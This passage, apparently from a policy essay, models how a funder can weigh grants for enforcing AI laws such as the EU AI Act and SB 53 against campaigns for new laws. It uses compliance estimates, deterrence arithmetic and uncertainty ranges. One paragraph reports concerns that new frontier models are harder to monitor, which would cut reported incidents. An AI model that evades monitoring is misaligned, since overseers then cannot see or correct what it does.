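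| 31 December 2028 | What share of the year's frontier models did outside experts test before release? | Leaders' compliance |

Some earlier signs will help too. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first letters were titled "Simple request for information", so a request backed by a fine would show that the Office is willing to escalate. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. If the final template appears well before December 2027, another delay to the high-risk rules becomes a little less likely. Uuk also relays a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That probably makes a ban on state AI laws without a federal replacement less likely,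 but it could make a federal law that replaces them more likely, so the effect on SB 53's survival is unclear.

The funder can also work out in advance how far each event should move the estimate. Suppose that the funder gives a 60% chance that the AI Office is a serious enforcer, in which case the leaders' compliance will be 0.93, and a 40% chance that it isn't, in which case their compliance will be 0.85. The average is about 0.9, as in the worked example. Suppose also that a serious enforcer has a 70% chance of opening proceedings by the end of January and a weak one has a 20% chance:

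Proceedings opened: chance of a serious enforcer rises to 84%, behaviour change 0.14
No proceedings: chance of a serious enforcer falls to 36%, behaviour change 0.12

In this example, compliance among the leading developers is 85% even under a weak enforcer, mostly because they would have run the tests anyway. A headline that greatly changes the funder's opinion of the AI Office should therefore change the estimated value of the law only slightly.

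Some of these indicators may become less reliable. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. If developers find it harder to tell what their models are doing, they will report fewer incidents even if just as many occur. A funder should therefore not treat a fall in reports as good news unless outside testers find the same trend.

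### When is enforcement a better grant than a new law?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the deterrence condition to India's data protection law, using partly invented figures. Complying costs a company 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year, while a breach that the regulator punishes costs it 250 crore in fines and 100 crore in reputational damage, so the company complies if the chance of punishment is above 2.9%.

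The book concludes that what matters is the regulator's ability to detect and punish breaches, and not the size of the fine. Changing its numbers shows why. If the chance of punishment were only 1%, the company would expect to lose 3.5 crore and would ignore the law:

Triple the fine: 0.01 × (750 + 100) = 8.5 crore, still less than the cost of complying
Triple the chance of punishment: 0.03 × (250 + 100) = 10.5 crore, enough to make the company comply

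Improving detection works better than raising fines because it also makes the loss of reputation more likely. This argument suits the AI Act, which already has large fines, but not SB 53, whose penalties are much smaller. Reputation could still make detection the better option for SB 53, but a campaign to raise the penalty might be a better use of a grant.

The formula lets a funder compare the two kinds of grant. Suppose that $1 million could pay for a campaign that raises a new law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and that the new law would have the same effect as the one in the worked example. The same money could instead pay for work on enforcing an existing law with those figures. That work has a 40% chance of success, which would raise the leaders' compliance from 0.9 to 0.92 and the second tier's from 0.5 to 0.6:

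New law: 0.05 × 0.132 = 0.0066
Enforcement: 0.4 × 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0109

Enforcement is worth about 65% more than the campaign, which would have to raise the new law's chance of passing by just over 8 percentage points to match it. But if the law required audits that removed twice as much risk for each developer that complied, a 5-point increase would make the campaign worth more than enforcement.

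Funding enforcement tends to be better than funding a new law when a demanding law already exists and many covered developers ignore it, as with Malawi's unused paint standard. Funding a new law is better when the existing one covers too few developers, requires too little of them or has penalties too small to matter, as with SB 53's narrow duty to report incidents. The comparison overstates the new law's value if its compliance figure assumes that somebody else will later pay for enforcement.

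A private funder can't hire staff for the AI Office, but it can pay for work the Office would find useful. In November 2026 the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, sent EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A funder could support researchers who develop such checks. It could also help companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies can file formal complaints with the Commission if they suspect a model's provider is breaking its GPAI duties, whereas the public complaints tool doesn't cover those duties, as Help Net Security explains.

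It is less clear how neglected this work is. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens's review of 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, found that "implementation-focused" policy advocacy was neglected. The term seems to mean getting governments to act on research, including by passing new laws, so the finding is not specific evidence that enforcement lacks money. A funder should also ask whether the regulator would have found the same breach without help.

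### Are these numbers too uncertain to use?

Every input in the worked example is a guess, and a sceptic could say that multiplying them only hides how little is known. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* notes that there is no standard way to measure whether an AI law has made models safer, so a funder may never find out whether 0.13 was right.

Climate funders have the same problem. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), who advise donors at Founders Pledge, estimated the uncertainty in the effect of a typical advocacy grant. They put it at threefold for whether someone else would have paid for the work, and tenfold each for the work's influence on policy, how well the policy works once adopted, and its global effects. Multiplied together, these make the total uncertainty about 3,000-fold.

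That total is probably too high if the four uncertainties are independent, because it assumes that all four inputs are at their worst or all at their best. If each figure is the width of a 90% range and the inputs are lognormally distributed, the combined 90% range is about 60-fold. It would approach 3,000-fold only if all four inputs moved together. Either way, the absolute value of the grant is very uncertain.

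Ackva and colleagues reply that funders mostly need to compare options, and that many uncertainties affect the options in similar ways. For example, nobody knows how much risk a full unit of behaviour change removes. But if the grants for enforcement and for a new law lead developers to run the same tests, this unknown figure multiplies the value of both grants, and enforcement stays 65% ahead whatever the figure is. The funder can then concentrate on the inputs that differ, such as each project's chance of success.

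The reply is convincing for choices between similar grants, because a funder who refuses to estimate compliance still has to choose, and will probably assume full obedience or no effect without saying so. The reply is much weaker for a choice between AI policy and malaria nets, where the unknown risk figure affects only one option and could change the answer by itself. Even for nets, where the data are far better, GiveWell's best guess for a programme in Uganda is 18 times the value of cash transfers, with a middle range of 7 to 27. GiveWell also considers expert opinion and the charity's record before it decides.
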